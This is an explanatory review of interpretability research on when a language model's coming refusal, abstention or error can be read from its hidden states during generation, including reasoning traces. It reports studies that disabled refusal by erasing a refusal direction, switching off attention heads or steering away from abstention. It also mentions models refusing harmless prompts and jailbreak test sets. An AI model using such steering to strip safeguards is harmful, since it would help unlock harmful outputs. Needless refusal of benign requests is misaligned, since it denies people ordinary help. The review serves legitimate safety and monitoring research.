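# How the Readability of a Language Model's Decisions Changes During Generation

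## What does it mean to read a decision from a model as it writes?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it computes long lists of numbers that the user never sees. These numbers often contain information about the whole reply before it begins. Researchers can train a simple classifier on them to predict whether the model will decline a request, admit ignorance or answer wrongly. In several experiments, the classifier works best at or near the start of the reply and less well later. This is odd, since one would expect a forecast to improve as the event gets closer.

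The pattern matters to developers who want to stop a bad reply early, because they have to choose which tokens to check. Checking requires access to the model's internals, so most published evidence comes from open-weight models (models that anyone can download) of up to about 32 billion parameters. The strongest commercial models are larger and closed, and the results may not carry over to them.

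### From prompt to reply

*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, is asked whether cells called osteoclasts deposit bone (option A) or resorb it (option B). The prompt ends with "Explanation:". The model writes that osteoclasts break down bone tissue, adds a sentence on the cells they develop from, and ends with option B.

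Before the model writes its response, it processes the prompt. Each token starts as a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector the output of attention, which brings in information from other positions, and then the output of a small network that works on each position separately (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*). The vector at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state. The seven models listed in *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) range from GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector, to Qwen2.5-7B, with 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per vector. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore gives Qwen2.5-7B 2,800 hidden states, and a researcher has to pick one or a few.

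At each position, attention combines information from that position and all earlier ones, but no later ones, using weights that add up to one. The last token of the prompt is therefore the first place where the whole prompt can influence a single hidden state, which makes it the natural place to look for a decision about the request. Ashok and May checked this on one of their question sets. Classifiers that used tokens from the first quarter of the question did little better than guessing, and performance jumped at the final tokens.

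In the osteoclast example, the last token of the prompt is the colon. Once the model has processed it through all the layers, it has a probability for every possible next token but has not yet produced one. Roy and colleagues call this point position 0. In the first generation step, the model produces a token and adds it to the text. From then on, as Li, Wang and Chen (2026) describe in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, each new token attends to the stored record of the prompt and of everything written so far, then adds one entry per layer to that record.

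Attention runs only backwards, so later tokens never alter the hidden states of earlier ones. The vector at the colon is the same after 500 tokens of reply as it was before the first, and later positions can still attend to it unless the serving software has dropped it to save memory. When people say a signal fades during generation, they are comparing vectors at different positions.

The other consequence is that token positions may not line up across studies. Chat models wrap the user's text in fixed formatting tokens, so position zero usually falls on a formatting token that is the same for every request. Some models also write a thinking trace, a stretch of reasoning before the final answer. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) take their earliest reading during generation at the first token of that trace, which, taken literally, is one token after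 position zero. They then take readings at 100 evenly spaced points across the trace, whatever its length. Roy and colleagues count single tokens and stop at position 4. A fifth of the way through a thinking trace may be hundreds of tokens in, so the two sets of curves are not directly comparable.

### Probes, projections and scores

The classifier in most of these studies is a linear probe. It takes a hidden state h and computes a score

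s = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w·h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by a weight, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b so that examples labeled "the model went on to refuse" score high and the others score low. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the method's use in language research to work from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors.

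A probe needs to be tested on examples it was not trained on, especially when each hidden state contains more numbers than there are examples, because a linear rule can then usually fit even random labels perfectly. Roy and colleagues had 500 trivia questions and, for Qwen2.5-7B, 3,584 numbers per hidden state. They therefore compressed the hidden states to between 97 and 184 components, penalised large weights, and scored each fifth of the data with a probe trained on the other four fifths.

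We can also picture w as an arrow in the space of hidden states. Dividing w·h by the length of w gives the projection of h onto that arrow, which is how far h lies in the arrow's direction. Another way to get an arrow, without fitting a probe, is to subtract the average hidden state of examples without a property from the average of those with it, as Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) do in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*. Arditi and colleagues used the same method when they found that refusal depends largely on one direction in each of 13 chat models. A difference of averages ignores how widely the hidden states scatter, whereas a fitted probe can tilt its arrow away from the noisier directions, so the two can behave differently on the same data.

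The usual measure of how good a set of scores is is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki (2024), in *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, explain it for medical tests as the probability that a randomly drawn patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly drawn person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so applying the sigmoid doesn't change it. Some papers also report balanced accuracy, which requires a fixed threshold and is the average of two shares, the positives the probe gets right and the negatives it gets right.

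The Fisher ratio is a second measure. For scores on a single scale it is the squared distance between the class means over the variance within the classes:

J = (μ₁ − μ₀)² / σ²

with σ² the average of the two classes' variances. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, link the two measures. If the difference between a random positive score and a random negative one follows a normal distribution, then AUROC = Φ(√(J/2)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

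Suppose the requests a model will refuse have an average score of 2, those it will grant have an average of 0, and the standard deviation within each group is 1. Then J is 4. If we draw one request from each group, the refused request's score minus the granted one's has mean 2 and variance 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero, which is Φ(1.41), or about 0.92. If the standard deviation within each group rises to 2, the difference still has mean 2, but its variance is 8 and its standard deviation is about 2.83. The AUROC drops to Φ(0.71), or about 0.76, and J drops to 1.

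The gap between the means has not changed. Readability, meaning how well a linear probe can recover the information at a given position, fell because the noise around the signal grew. The same thing could happen during generation. At position zero, every request may sit on the same formatting token. Fifty tokens later, each reply is in the middle of a different sentence, and the hidden state also has to carry whatever is needed for the next word. Whether this explains the measured declines would have to be tested. Readability can also stay the same while the signal shrinks in absolute terms. If the gap halves to 1 and the standard deviation falls to 0.5, the AUROC stays at 0.92.

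Fisher ratios from different papers can be on different scales. Ri and colleagues work with whole hidden states instead of scores. They divide the squared distance between the two mean vectors by the variance summed over both classes and every dimension. On the first version of the example, their formula gives 2 instead of 4. Adding 99 dimensions with the same scatter and no gap between the groups lowers the ratio to 0.02, but a probe that uses only the informative dimension still has an AUROC of 0.92. A fall in this ratio therefore means that the separation has shrunk relative to the total variance of the hidden states, not necessarily that a probe would do worse.

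### Three judgments, two kinds of label

Lim and colleagues use "refusal" to mean declining a request for safety reasons, even when the model is able to comply. Abstention is declining because there is not enough basis for a reliable answer, for example because the question rests on a false premise. Uncertainty about correctness applies when the model does answer but the answer may be wrong.

Refusal and abstention can look alike in a model's output, so Lim and colleagues separated them by steering, which means adding a multiple of some direction to the hidden states while the model generates. They asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (Cleopatra). When steered towards abstention, Llama 3.1 replied that there was "no record of any famous historical figure" who fitted. When steered by the same amount towards refusal, it replied, "I can't provide information on that."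 Gemma 3, also steered towards refusal, objected that the answer would be sexually suggestive.

The two behaviours are not independent, though. When Lim and colleagues steered three models away from abstention, the models answered between 72 and 100 percent of harmful requests. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) goes further and reports that the two behaviours share a dominant direction, and that features specific to each emerge sharply only in the final layers. The experiments used different contrasts, which may explain the difference in emphasis. On either account, a probe for one behaviour may pick up some of the other.

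Papers also differ in what they call abstention. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) includes refusal because of potential harm. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test set of questions that a model should not answer directly, uses the word for expressing ignorance or high uncertainty and for pointing out flaws in the question. Here, refusal and abstention have the separate meanings that Lim and colleagues give them.

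Predicting whether a model's answer is correct differs from predicting its confidence, for example the probability it gave to the tokens it wrote, because correctness depends on the world as well as the model. Ashok and May could predict low-confidence answers in a small share of cases, but their probes failed to predict whether a multiple-choice answer would be wrong. They attribute this failure to the need for knowledge that the model lacks.

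Some labels describe what the model will do, others what the text already in its context contains, and papers on "truthfulness" or "refusal" use both. Three of the four benchmarks in Guo and colleagues place a statement in the prompt and label it true or false. In the fourth, TruthfulQA, the label records whether the model's own answer, not yet written when the probe runs, contains an error. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, use both kinds of label in one experiment, where a model steers an agent through a small maze. One label is the move the model names when they cut its reasoning short and force it to choose. The other is whether the goal lies to the left or the right.

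The confusion is easy to fall into when studying refusal. Arditi and colleagues and Lim and colleagues both start from a contrast between harmful and harmless prompts to find their refusal directions, but harmfulness is a label about the text. Earlier steering experiments, which Lim and colleagues review, indicate that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. The two don't match when a model grants a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Ri and colleagues avoid the problem by labelling only the final reply, which they count as a refusal if at least three of four safety classifiers classify it as one.

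What we should expect over time also depends on the kind of label. A false statement in the prompt stays false however long the reply gets, but a coming refusal gradually turns into text, and after a few tokens a probe may be reading little more than the emitted word "sorry".

### Four things that could fade

"The signal decays" can refer to at least four quantities.

Most studies plot probe accuracy, usually as AUROC at each position. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that a low value may mean the information is missing or just not linearly accessible, and Dimofte and colleagues add that a poor choice of layer or token can make a signal look absent when it isn't. Accuracy also depends on whether researchers fit a new probe at every position or reuse the one from position zero, since a reused probe will fail if the same information is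 now encoded along a different direction.

Even a high value shows only that information is available in a hidden state, not that the model uses it, a standard caution that appears in *What do your logits know?* (2026). In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also urge care about what follows from the presence of information. Roy and colleagues encountered this problem when they steered seven models along the direction that separated wrong answers from right ones, and no wrong answers became right. The direction may accompany errors without causing them, or steering at one layer and one position may have been too crude, and their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

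Projection strength is the average projection onto a fixed direction, or the gap in that average between two groups. As the worked example shows, the gap can hold steady while accuracy falls. Both groups' scores can also drift the same way. If every score rises by 3, the average rises with no change in AUROC, but an alarm with a fixed threshold starts going off for the wrong requests.

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) instead measures the prompt's trace in the hidden state. It follows two prompts, which might differ in one word, with the same human-written text, so any difference between the hidden states after t tokens of that text must come from the prompts. In ordinary generation, the two prompts would lead to different replies, which would also make the hidden states differ. The paper then compares the part of the difference that is common to many continuations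 with the spread of hidden states across those continuations, so this measure also compares a gap with noise. The decision can still be readable when the trace is small. Three sentences into an apology, a model's current hidden state may retain little of the prompt, but later tokens can still attend to the refusal in the text.

The last quantity is how much later steps can still change the outcome, which can be measured without hidden states. Ri and colleagues cut a thinking trace at some point, generate eight final replies from the same beginning, and take the share q that are refusals. Their "continuation variance" is 4q(1 − q), averaged over several traces. It is 0 if all eight replies agree, about 0.44 if one differs, and 1 if they split evenly; coin flips would average 0.875 with eight replies. A value near zero is a sign of commitment, the point after which different continuations of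 the same text almost always end the same way. Continuation variance does not depend on how well a probe reads the decision at that point, so eight refusals out of eight give zero whether the probe's AUROC is 0.95 or 0.6.

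## When can a refusal be read, and does the signal fade?

Ri and colleagues ran the most direct test, on four reasoning models, which write a thinking trace before they answer: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning (14 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-20B. Their probing experiments used 2,500 harmful prompts and 6,750 benign ones, both chosen to be difficult. Most of the harmful prompts are jailbreaks, which disguise a request so that the model will grant it, and the benign ones tend to trigger needless refusals. The models made many mistakes. Qwen3-8B complied with 87 percent of the harmful prompts, and GPT-OSS-20B refused 45 percent of the benign ones in the main test set. These mistakes make the test more informative, because a probe that only distinguished harmful prompts from benign ones could not predict which prompts a model would refuse within either set.

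### Before the thinking starts

Ri and colleagues generated one reply per prompt and took the last-layer hidden state at the first token of the thinking trace. They compressed it to 100 components and trained a linear probe to predict whether their safety classifiers would count the final answer as a refusal. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95 and a balanced accuracy of 0.76 to 0.88, even though the answer could be thousands of tokens away.

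The first token alone barely predicted refusal. A control classifier given only that token scored between 0.50 and 0.60 on the pooled prompts, while the hidden-state probe scored between 0.90 and 0.97, so the probe was using more than the identity of the token. But the control is easy to beat if a model opens most of its traces with the same few words. A classifier trained on the full text of the request would be a harder test, and would show how much of the forecast depends on the model's internals.

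A refusal can be predicted even before that first token. Ri and colleagues trained separate probes at 20 evenly spaced positions in the input, leaving out the formatting tokens. Readability was weak for most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end in all four models, much as Ashok and May had found for their question sets. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) points to the same region by copying hidden states between matched malicious and benign prompts and measuring the effect on refusal. Across 40 pairs, the effect was largest at the tokens right after the harmful words, such as the question mark, then weakened and partly recovered at the last position before the reply.

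Researchers studied position zero before thinking traces became common. An ordinary chat model usually refuses in its first few words, so the decision has to be in place by then. Arditi and colleagues relied on this in 2024 when they took their candidate refusal directions from the formatting tokens between the request and the reply. They also relied on it to estimate whether a model would refuse, using the probability it gave to typical opening tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot". Erasing the chosen direction disabled refusal in models of up to 72 billion parameters, and adding it made Gemma 7B decline to list the health benefits of yoga. Because they erased the direction at every token position, the experiment does not show when the model needs it.

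*Investigating Alignment Signals in Initial Token Representations* tested timing more directly with a logistic probe on the first token of the assistant's turn, which predicted refusals with 93.1 percent accuracy on held-out prompts. Changing the hidden states at that token could also change whether the model refused. Later work has complicated the account of refusal as a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, computes a separate direction for each of its evaluation sets and compares the features behind them. But the general finding that a refusal can be read at or just before the start of the output has held up in both chat and reasoning models.

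### A valley in the middle

When a chat model refuses in its first sentence, the signal has little time to fade. Reasoning models are more informative because they write at length before answering, and the decision has to last through all of that text. Ri and colleagues therefore split the reasoning traces by how the reply turned out and calculated the Fisher ratio between the two groups at 100 points along the trace.

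Separation follows a U-shaped curve. It is high at the first thinking token, drops through the body of the trace, and rises again as the thinking ends. All four models show this "refusal valley". So do five others that Ri and colleagues added as a check, including Qwen3-32B and two models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model.

The curve doesn't show how much worse a probe would do at the bottom of the valley, because Ri and colleagues report AUROC for the prompt and the first thinking token, but only the Fisher ratio for the rest of the trace. As noted earlier, their version of that ratio can fall a long way without a probe doing any worse.

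*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) trained a linear probe on hidden states from thinking traces to predict whether the final response would be safe. The probe did significantly better than people, strong language models and text classifiers that read the same traces, and it performed well on early segments. It predicts safety rather than refusal, but the two overlap heavily on harmful prompts.

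Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, found a similar dip in AUROC itself. Their probes classified prompts as harmful or harmless from the vectors that attention and the small per-position networks (MLPs) add at each layer. They tested six models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families at six places: the start of the assistant's turn, the start of the thinking, a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the thinking, and just before the first token of the answer. AUROC fell during the thinking and recovered just before the answer, staying above chance throughout.

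The harmfulness label describes the prompt, so it stays the same throughout the thinking. If its readability dips and recovers anyway, then a dip in the readability of refusal doesn't have to mean that the model's decision has changed or become uncertain. Weng and colleagues suggest that reasoning tokens also have to encode task content, which dilutes the signal without removing it.

### How early is the outcome settled?

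We can also measure how often the outcome still changes, without using hidden states. Ri and colleagues cut traces at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of their length and measured continuation variance, the disagreement among replies generated from the same cut trace. In all four models, the average was already below 0.2 at the 20 percent cut, far below the value of 1 for an even split, and it fell further after that. An average of 0.2 would result, for example, if a fifth of the cut traces led to evenly split replies and the rest led to unanimous ones.

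This measure alone can miss a reversal between two cut points. A trace that produced eight refusals when cut at 20 percent and eight compliant replies when cut at 60 percent would have zero variance at both points. Ri and colleagues have other evidence against frequent reversals. They had three commercial models label each sentence in a sample of traces as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. In between 15 and 34 percent of traces, the labels swung at least once between refusal and compliance. The researchers then generated 100 replies from just before each swing and 100 from just after it. Between 71 and 92 percent of the swings had no statistically significant effect on the outcome, and about three quarters happened when at least 95 percent of the replies already agreed.

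Turning thinking off changed the majority outcome for 3 to 30 percent of prompts, depending on the model and the prompt set. Thinking tended to make three of the models comply more, with harmful and benign prompts alike, and it made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, focused on prompts where the reasoning trace affects whether the model refuses. They generated five traces for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers for each trace, then selected prompts for which the outcome varied widely between traces but hardly at all between answers from the same trace. For 32 such prompts per model, they regenerated the rest of the trace and the answer ten times after each sentence. The variation in outcome fell sharply early in the trace for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, often after the first sentence, but shrank gradually for GPT-OSS-20B.

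The first sentence of a trace could determine whether the model complied or refused, even when it didn't appear to. When the Llama-based model's trace opened with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", the model nearly always complied. When it opened with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", the model refused in all 15 attempts.

This limits how well any probe can do at position zero. The hidden state there depends only on the prompt, so it is the same whether a trace ends in refusal or compliance, and a probe can at best estimate the probability of each. How close its AUROC can get to 1 depends on how many prompts in the test set can lead to either outcome. For these prompts, a reading taken after the first sentence should be more accurate than one taken before it.

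Once a model has written part of its thinking trace, its decision is partly stored in that text. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tried to reverse refusals in the same Llama-based model by steering its hidden states. This worked in 39 percent of cases when they kept the original thinking trace and in 70 percent when they deleted it. When the model rewrote its trace under steering, the success rate was 94 percent, and the rewritten trace kept 48 percent of that effect after they switched the steering off. A probe that reads one hidden state mid-trace can therefore miss information that the model can still recover by attending to its earlier sentences.

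*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) also suggests that a single early state does not fully explain a refusal. In a multilingual model, adding a "harmful" direction at the tenth layer during one pass raised the probability of a refusal token for about two layers before the effect vanished. Adding it at every generation step restored refusals, with a recovery of 0.65. Repeated steering is a much larger intervention than steering once, so the comparison is not quite fair, but the results are consistent with a refusal that the model builds up over several steps.

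### A drop at the first generated token

So far, the start of the output looks like the best place to read a refusal. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the refusal signal in reasoning models collapses at that point, which seems to contradict this.

The researchers compared three reasoning models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output with ordinary chat models from the same families: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. To find a refusal direction for each layer, they switched off the attention heads that contributed most to refusals in the chat model and recorded how the hidden states changed. They then projected both models' hidden states onto these directions and averaged the results over the layers.

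The directions carried over from one type of model to the other. Steering the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model along them lowered its rate of harmful replies from 45 percent to 21 percent, and steering it the opposite way raised the rate to 75 percent.

While processing a harmful prompt, the two models in a pair had partly similar projections. At the first generated token, the chat model's projection stayed high and the reasoning model's fell sharply. (The paper numbers this token 0, but it comes one step after this report's position zero.) Yang, Yu and colleagues subtracted the gap between the two models at the last prompt token from the gap at the first generated token, then divided the result by the average absolute size of the four projections. Over 100 harmful prompts per pair, the gap widened by 189 percent of that average for the Llama pair, 20 percent for the smaller Qwen pair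 and 100 percent for the larger one.

These percentages are easy to misread, since a signal can't fall by 189 percent of itself without changing sign. Suppose both models start with a projection of 1 and the chat model stays there. A reasoning model would score 21 percent if it fell to 0.8, 100 percent if it fell to 0.2, and 189 percent if it fell to −0.8. The three pairs range from a modest dip to something like a reversal.

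To test whether the drop affects behaviour, the researchers made the reasoning models begin their thinking with the word "Safety". On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, the share of unsafe replies fell from 49 to 20 percent in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 37 to 4 percent in the 8-billion-parameter one. Longer prefixes, up to "Let's think about safety first.", did not do consistently better.

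This shows that the first token strongly influences what follows. It is weaker evidence that the fall in the projection causes the unsafe replies, because the word "Safety" also gives the model a topic to continue. Adding the refusal direction at the first token tests this more directly, and it had a similar effect, reducing unsafe replies to 15 and 7 percent. However, the size of the drop does not correspond to how unsafe a model is. The 7-billion-parameter model had by far the smallest drop of the three, yet it gave more unsafe replies than the 8-billion-parameter model, which had the largest.

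The 8-billion-parameter model's projection also fell noticeably around the first generated token on harmless prompts, which further weakens the safety interpretation. The 7-billion-parameter model's projection stayed fairly stable. Part of the drop may simply reflect how thinking traces begin. Yang, Yu and colleagues found that the vast majority of traces began with words like "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model later refused. A chat model about to refuse writes "I'm sorry" at this point, so the comparison is between the start of a refusal and the start of a thinking trace.

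### A drop just before the answer

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, place the drop at the opposite end of the trace. They trained a linear probe on last-layer hidden states at the final token before the answer, which belongs to a fixed sequence of tokens that closes the thinking. The refusal examples were harmful prompts the model had refused, and the non-refusal examples were harmless prompts it had answered normally. The probe was more than 95 percent accurate on held-out examples. They then applied the same probe to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the thinking, and called the probability it gave for refusal the refusal score.

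In the models that did poorly on safety tests, including the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that Yang, Yu and colleagues used, the refusal score rose gradually and then stayed high through the thinking, at a level comparable to that in better-aligned models. It dropped abruptly in the last few tokens before the answer, and the drop was larger in deeper layers. In Phi and Qwen3-Thinking models, which refuse more reliably, the score dropped little or not at all, and sometimes rose at the end.

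Yin and colleagues also traced the drop to a few attention heads that make refusal less likely. Switching off 3 percent of the heads lowered the rate of harmful replies to below 10 percent. On one of the two test sets, the rate had been a little over 30 percent. Cutting the thinking short made the drop smaller and refusals more common, which agrees with Ri and colleagues' finding that thinking made most of their models more compliant.

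A high probe score in mid-trace could mean that these models are set to refuse until the last moment, which is the more natural reading, or only that the prompt is harmful. The researchers took all of the probe's positive examples from harmful prompts and all of its negative examples from harmless ones, so it could reach high accuracy by detecting harmfulness alone, whether or not the model was going to refuse.

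The cliff occurs at the tokens where Yin and colleagues trained the probe, or within a few tokens of them, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of applying the probe to unfamiliar positions, where probes often fail. The plateau does rely on such positions, which makes the low score at the end more trustworthy than the plateau. If the model is about to comply, a low refusal score is also the correct forecast, and the signal has not faded.

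### Do the curves disagree?

| Study | What it tracks | Models | Position scale | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ri and colleagues | Separation between eventual refusals and eventual compliance (Fisher ratio) | Nine reasoning models, 7 to 32 billion parameters | 100 points across the thinking trace | High, low, high |
| Weng and colleagues | AUROC for harmful against harmless prompts | Six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Six places from the start of the reply to the start of the answer | High, lower, high |
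| Yang, Yu and colleagues | Average projection onto refusal directions | Three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, each with a matched chat model | Single tokens around the start of the output | Sharp drop at the first generated token |
| Yin and colleagues | Score from one probe trained at the end of the thinking | Reasoning models with strong and weak safety behaviour | 0 to 100, from the first prompt token to the end of the thinking | Rise, plateau, then a drop in weakly aligned models |

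Three of these studies test DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and find three different curves, so differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement. At the first generated token, Ri and colleagues find strong separation, while Yang, Yu and colleagues find that the projection collapses. These findings can both be true if the projection falls equally in traces that will end in refusal and those that will end in compliance, leaving the gap between the groups unchanged. The projection also drops on harmless prompts, and refusals and compliant replies both open with "Okay". Both observations suggest that the two groups shift together.

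A high refusal score and a low Fisher ratio are also compatible in the middle of the trace. If the hidden states on harmful prompts mostly reflect that the prompt is harmful, Yin and colleagues' probe will give a high score whether or not the model goes on to refuse, and traces that end in refusal will be hard to separate from those that don't. If the score then fell only in the compliant traces at the end, the two groups would become easier to separate, as Ri and colleagues observed. Plotting the refusal score separately for the two outcomes would test this explanation.

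The position scales also hide some features. The scale in Yin and colleagues' curves includes the prompt, so the first generated token falls at a different percentage for each example. Averaging the curves would therefore blur a dip that lasted one or two tokens. A study limited to the tokens around the start of the output cannot detect a recovery at the end.

The evidence for an early peak comes mainly from Ri and colleagues' nine models, with support from the dip that Weng and colleagues measured and from the earlier probes on chat models. None of these results shows a steady decline. The two U-shaped curves recover before the answer, and the refusal score in weakly aligned models stays high for most of the trace, then falls within a few tokens. In the Qwen models that Weng and colleagues studied, the push towards typical refusal words was weak at all three points inside the trace and jumped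 just before the answer. That measure is bound to be low during the thinking, because the next word is rarely the start of a refusal, but a monitor looking for an imminent refusal would still find its strongest evidence late.

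## When can abstention and uncertainty be read, and do those signals fade?

The clearest claim that uncertainty fades comes from Roy and colleagues, who tested their seven models on trivia questions from TriviaQA. They trained probes at positions 0 to 4 to predict whether the model's answer would be wrong, then compared the probes with output confidence, computed from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote.

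| Model | Probe AUROC at position 0 | Probe AUROC at position 4 | p-value for the change | Best probe AUROC | Output confidence AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 0.619 | 0.633 | 0.864 | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.481 | 0.551 | 0.596 | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.631 | 0.647 | 0.680 | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.012 | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 0.658 | 0.592 | 0.054 | 0.705 | 0.730 |
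| Pythia-6.9B | 0.603 | 0.604 | 0.989 | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.630 | 0.601 | 0.038 | 0.671 | 0.752 |

AUROC fell in three of the seven models, stayed flat in Pythia-6.9B and rose slightly in the three smallest. It fell by just 0.029 in Qwen2.5-7B, the only model with instruction training.

The statistical evidence for these drops is weak. Roy and colleagues ran a paired t-test on five differences per model, one for each fifth of the data. They report that only the Pythia-1.4B result remains significant after a Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold when researchers run several tests. But with seven tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007, and theirs is 0.012, so none of the results remains significant. The five differences also aren't independent, because any two of the probes share three quarters of their training data, and this tends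 to make p-values too small.

Roy and colleagues' best probe scores, chosen across all five positions, are higher than the position-zero scores in every model (0.726 against 0.663 in Pythia-1.4B). If detection peaks at position zero in the larger models, as they state, the two scores should be equal in those models. Either a probe did better at an intermediate position, or the two sets of scores come from different layers, in which case the size of the decline may depend on the layer.

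Output confidence beats the best probe in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. The paper's text mentions six such models and gives confidence a larger lead than the table does, 0.157 instead of 0.101 for Pythia-6.9B and 0.087 instead of 0.081 for Qwen2.5-7B. We get 0.157 if we use Pythia-6.9B's score at position 4 instead of its best score. The claim that models below 400 million parameters carry no usable signal is less well supported, since the best probe for GPT-2 Small did slightly better than the one for Qwen2.5-7B.

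### Confidence in the first token

Roy and colleagues conclude that probes are still useful because they can give a warning before the model writes anything, whereas measuring output confidence requires a written answer. However, the model's probabilities for the first token are already available at position zero, and they are informative.

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, take the K most likely candidates for the first token of the answer, rescale their probabilities to add up to one, and compute

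φ = 1 − H / log K, with H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

H is the entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and log K when all K tokens are equally likely. First-token confidence φ therefore ranges from 0 (no preference) to 1 (certainty).

Suppose K is 4 and the model gives its top four tokens probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. With natural logarithms, H is 0.17 and log K is 1.39, so φ is 0.88. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, H rises to 0.94 and φ falls to 0.32. Gabriel and Wang use K = 100, which gives higher values for the same probabilities. In the second case, φ would be 0.80 if the other 96 tokens had zero probability.

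Gabriel and Wang compared φ with a sampling method that needs much more computation. It generates one ordinary answer and ten random samples, uses a second model to group answers with the same meaning, and scores the ordinary answer by the share of samples that agree with it. On 1,000 questions from each of two trivia sets, with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, φ had an average AUROC of 0.820 and the sampling method 0.793. The advantage was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and question set, so they describe the two methods as roughly matched. Combining the methods added only 0.021 to the AUROC of φ alone. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number did worse, at 0.700.

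For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, φ reached 0.772, while Roy and colleagues' probe reached 0.630 at position zero. The two experiments used different question samples and graders, so the gap is approximate, but it suggests that the low probe score understates what the model's internals contain. When a reply starts directly with the answer, φ is a function of the last-layer hidden state at position zero. Entropy is not a linear function of that state, so a linear probe can miss it. Roy and colleagues also tried a small neural network, which improved on the linear probe by about one percent at most, but 500 questions may be too few for a network to learn such a function.

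First-token confidence can't flag a false answer that a model gives with high probability, because a wrong name with a probability of 0.97 scores the same as a right one. It can also be low when the answer is correct. Asked who wrote Hamlet, a model might split its probability between "William" and "Shakespeare", both of which begin a correct answer. Gabriel and Wang tested only short answers and do not expect the result to carry over to long ones, where one token can't represent every claim. Even on TriviaQA, after they controlled for correctness, φ was slightly lower for longer answers from two of the three models.

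Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tracked entropy token by token in Llama-3.1-8B's answers to TriviaQA questions. It was highest at the first answer token and dropped sharply afterwards. First-token entropy separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as average entropy over the whole answer, but entropy at the second and third tokens did much worse.

They then supplied the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. Across 16 models of up to 72 billion parameters, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions with answers of at least two tokens. Some of that gain must come from the hint, since the first token rules out most other answers. But models also continued a correct start more confidently than an incorrect one of the same type and prior probability, which suggests that they often had stored the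 fact but failed to start the answer.

This gives a simple reason why the signal fades in short answers. The model chooses between answers at the first token, and the tokens after it mostly spell out the choice. Low entropy at the third token of a name shows that the model can predict how the name continues, which it may do equally well for a wrong name.

### The clock may restart with each claim

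If uncertainty fades because the model has picked an answer, this should happen many times in a long reply, once for each claim. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, tested this on RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which annotators marked false or unsupported spans. They recomputed the output probabilities of four models, including Llama-2-70B-chat, and checked how well entropy and similar measures separated the marked tokens from the rest.

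At the first token of a false span, entropy had an AUROC close to 0.8 in all four models. At later tokens of the same span, every measure was only slightly better than guessing. The median span was about six to eight tokens long, depending on the model, so these measures could barely detect most of a typical false claim. Entropy drops sharply once a false claim has begun, possibly because the model is conditioning on its own words.

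Snel and Oh found the same pattern wherever the false span appeared in the response. It may therefore be more useful to measure position from the start of the current claim than from the start of the response. A monitor that checked only position zero would miss a false date in the fourth sentence, even if the model's uncertainty was detectable just before it wrote the date.

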